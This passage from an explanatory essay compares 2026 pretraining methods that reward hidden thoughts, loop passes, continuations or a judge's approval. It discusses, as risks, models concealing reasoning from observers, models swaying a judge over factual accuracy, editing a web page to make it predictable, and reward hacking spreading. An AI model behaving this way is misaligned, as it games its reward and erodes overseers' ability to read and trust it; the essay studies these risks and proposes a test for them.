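For example, suppose the teacher would stop after three passes and give the true token a probability of 0.50, and let λ be 0.2. If the model stops after two passes and gives the token 0.45, its reward is −0.105 for accuracy plus 0.2 for the pass it saved, or about 0.095. If it stops after four passes and gives the token 0.55, its reward is 0.095 for accuracy minus 0.2 for the extra pass, or about −0.105. Training would favor stopping after two passes.

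This is close to the value of computation. Of these methods, LoopRPT comes nearest to explicitly rewarding a goal about computation. The training program adds random noise to the hidden states, tries different stopping points and reinforces the ones that score well. It also trains the network to predict well in early passes.

In the larger version of Ouro, with 2.6 billion weights, accuracy on the hardest tokens rose from 34.4% to 37.2%, while the average number of passes fell from 3.51 to 2.28. Penalizing computation reduced it without lowering accuracy. Like the router in mixture-of-recursions models, though, the network can't get more passes than its designers allow.

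Hidden reasoning has a disadvantage for safety because nobody can read it the way Hatamizadeh and colleagues read the 50 thoughts in their study. Nordby hoped that researchers could look inside predictors fairly easily, since a predictor without goals has no reason to obscure how it works, but warned that a reward that depends on a network's activations will shape those activations. Tang and colleagues reward hidden states only for the predictions they lead to, which seems less likely to encourage concealment than rewarding how the states look to an observer.

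### Rewarding whole passages

Other methods from 2026 score longer stretches of text. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) picks positions where the next token is hard to predict and has the model write a short run of tokens at each one. The reward is the average similarity between the hidden states of that run and those of the true continuation, so a word with nearly the right meaning can earn partial credit.

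In this method, each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. This can favor a first token that isn't the most likely one, even though the true text never changes. Suppose the phone keyboard writes both words of a message by itself and gets a point for each word that matches what the person wrote. "Call" and a guessed name earn an expected 0.6 + 0.06 = 0.66 points. "Thank you" earns 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, because when the first word is right, the second always is too. The keyboard should therefore start with the less likely word, because the word after it is easier to predict.

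In the keyboard table, the next word was either fixed or affected by the guess. Here the target is fixed, but the first guess changes what the keyboard will write next, which is enough for a distorted guess to score better. The effect stays within the model's own output. Partial credit for similar words could make it larger or smaller, depending on the text.

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, go further and drop the requirement to match the text. Their model reads part of a document and writes the next 128 tokens. A second language model judges several candidates, including the first model's attempts, the original text and an improved version of it. Training then favors the candidate judged best, sometimes by contrasting it with the worst.

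The judge assesses quality, safety and factual accuracy. Compared with ordinary training, the method improved factual accuracy by 36.2% and safety by 18.5% in relative terms. Tan and colleagues also propose a later stage in which the model learns to insert thoughts into a text and a judge rewards it for useful ones.

A model can influence a judge but not a fixed text. Tan and colleagues found that their judge initially rated passages that seemed complete above passages that fit the context. If they hadn't trained it to stop doing this, the model could have earned rewards by writing passages that seemed complete, whether or not they made sense. The more the reward depends on a judge's opinion, the more training can favor changing that opinion over getting the facts right.

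### How far the rewards reach

The methods differ in how far ahead the reward looks and in what the rewarded actions can affect:

| Method | What earns the reward | How far ahead it reaches | What the rewarded action can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | Probability given to each true token | One token for outputs, the rest of the text for activations | The network's own computation |
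| Quiet-STaR | A thought that helps more than average | Several tokens | The model's own predictions |
| Reinforcement Pre-Training | A correct guess | One guess, usually a token | The model's own guess |
| RLP | A thought's contribution to one prediction | One token | The model's own prediction |
| LoopRPT | Accuracy minus a charge for extra passes | One token | Hidden states and when to stop |
| Reinforced Fast Weights | Similarity to the true continuation | A short run of tokens | The model's own later tokens |
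| Self-improving pretraining | A judge's approval | 128 tokens | The judge's verdict |

Except for the last, these methods don't reward any action for its effect on something outside the computation. They do teach models to do things because they improve a prediction, which ordinary log loss does only through activations. So some predictive training now rewards instrumental behavior. These methods still keep the model's actions separate from the text it has to predict.

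That separation is easy to lose. A developer could let a model trained with RLP search the web before each prediction and reward the searches that helped. The reward formula would stay the same, but the thoughts would now lead to requests that other computers act on. If the model could also edit a page before predicting its text, an edit that made the page more predictable would earn a reward. The proof that thoughts and text are independent would then no longer apply.

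Reinforcement learning on long tasks already rewards models for the effects of their actions, and the study of reward hacking showed that what a model learns in that training can spread to other behavior. It is not yet known whether a habit of writing useful thoughts spreads in a similar way. The evaluations of Reinforcement Pre-Training and RLP measure accuracy and describe the thoughts, but they don't test whether the models would act on anything outside the text to improve a prediction.

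Some of the materials for such a test already exist. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained matched models from the same starting point, one with RLP and others with ordinary log loss. Researchers could give each model a version of the page-reopening test with an unfamiliar tool, such as a program that simplifies the document, and see which models use it without instructions. The RLP model is better at reasoning, so it might use the tool more often because it understands the tool better. The researchers would therefore first need to check that all the models could use the tool when told to. If the RLP model still used it more often on its own, and did so mainly when the tool would improve its prediction, that would be evidence that rewarding useful thoughts had taught it something broader than how to think.
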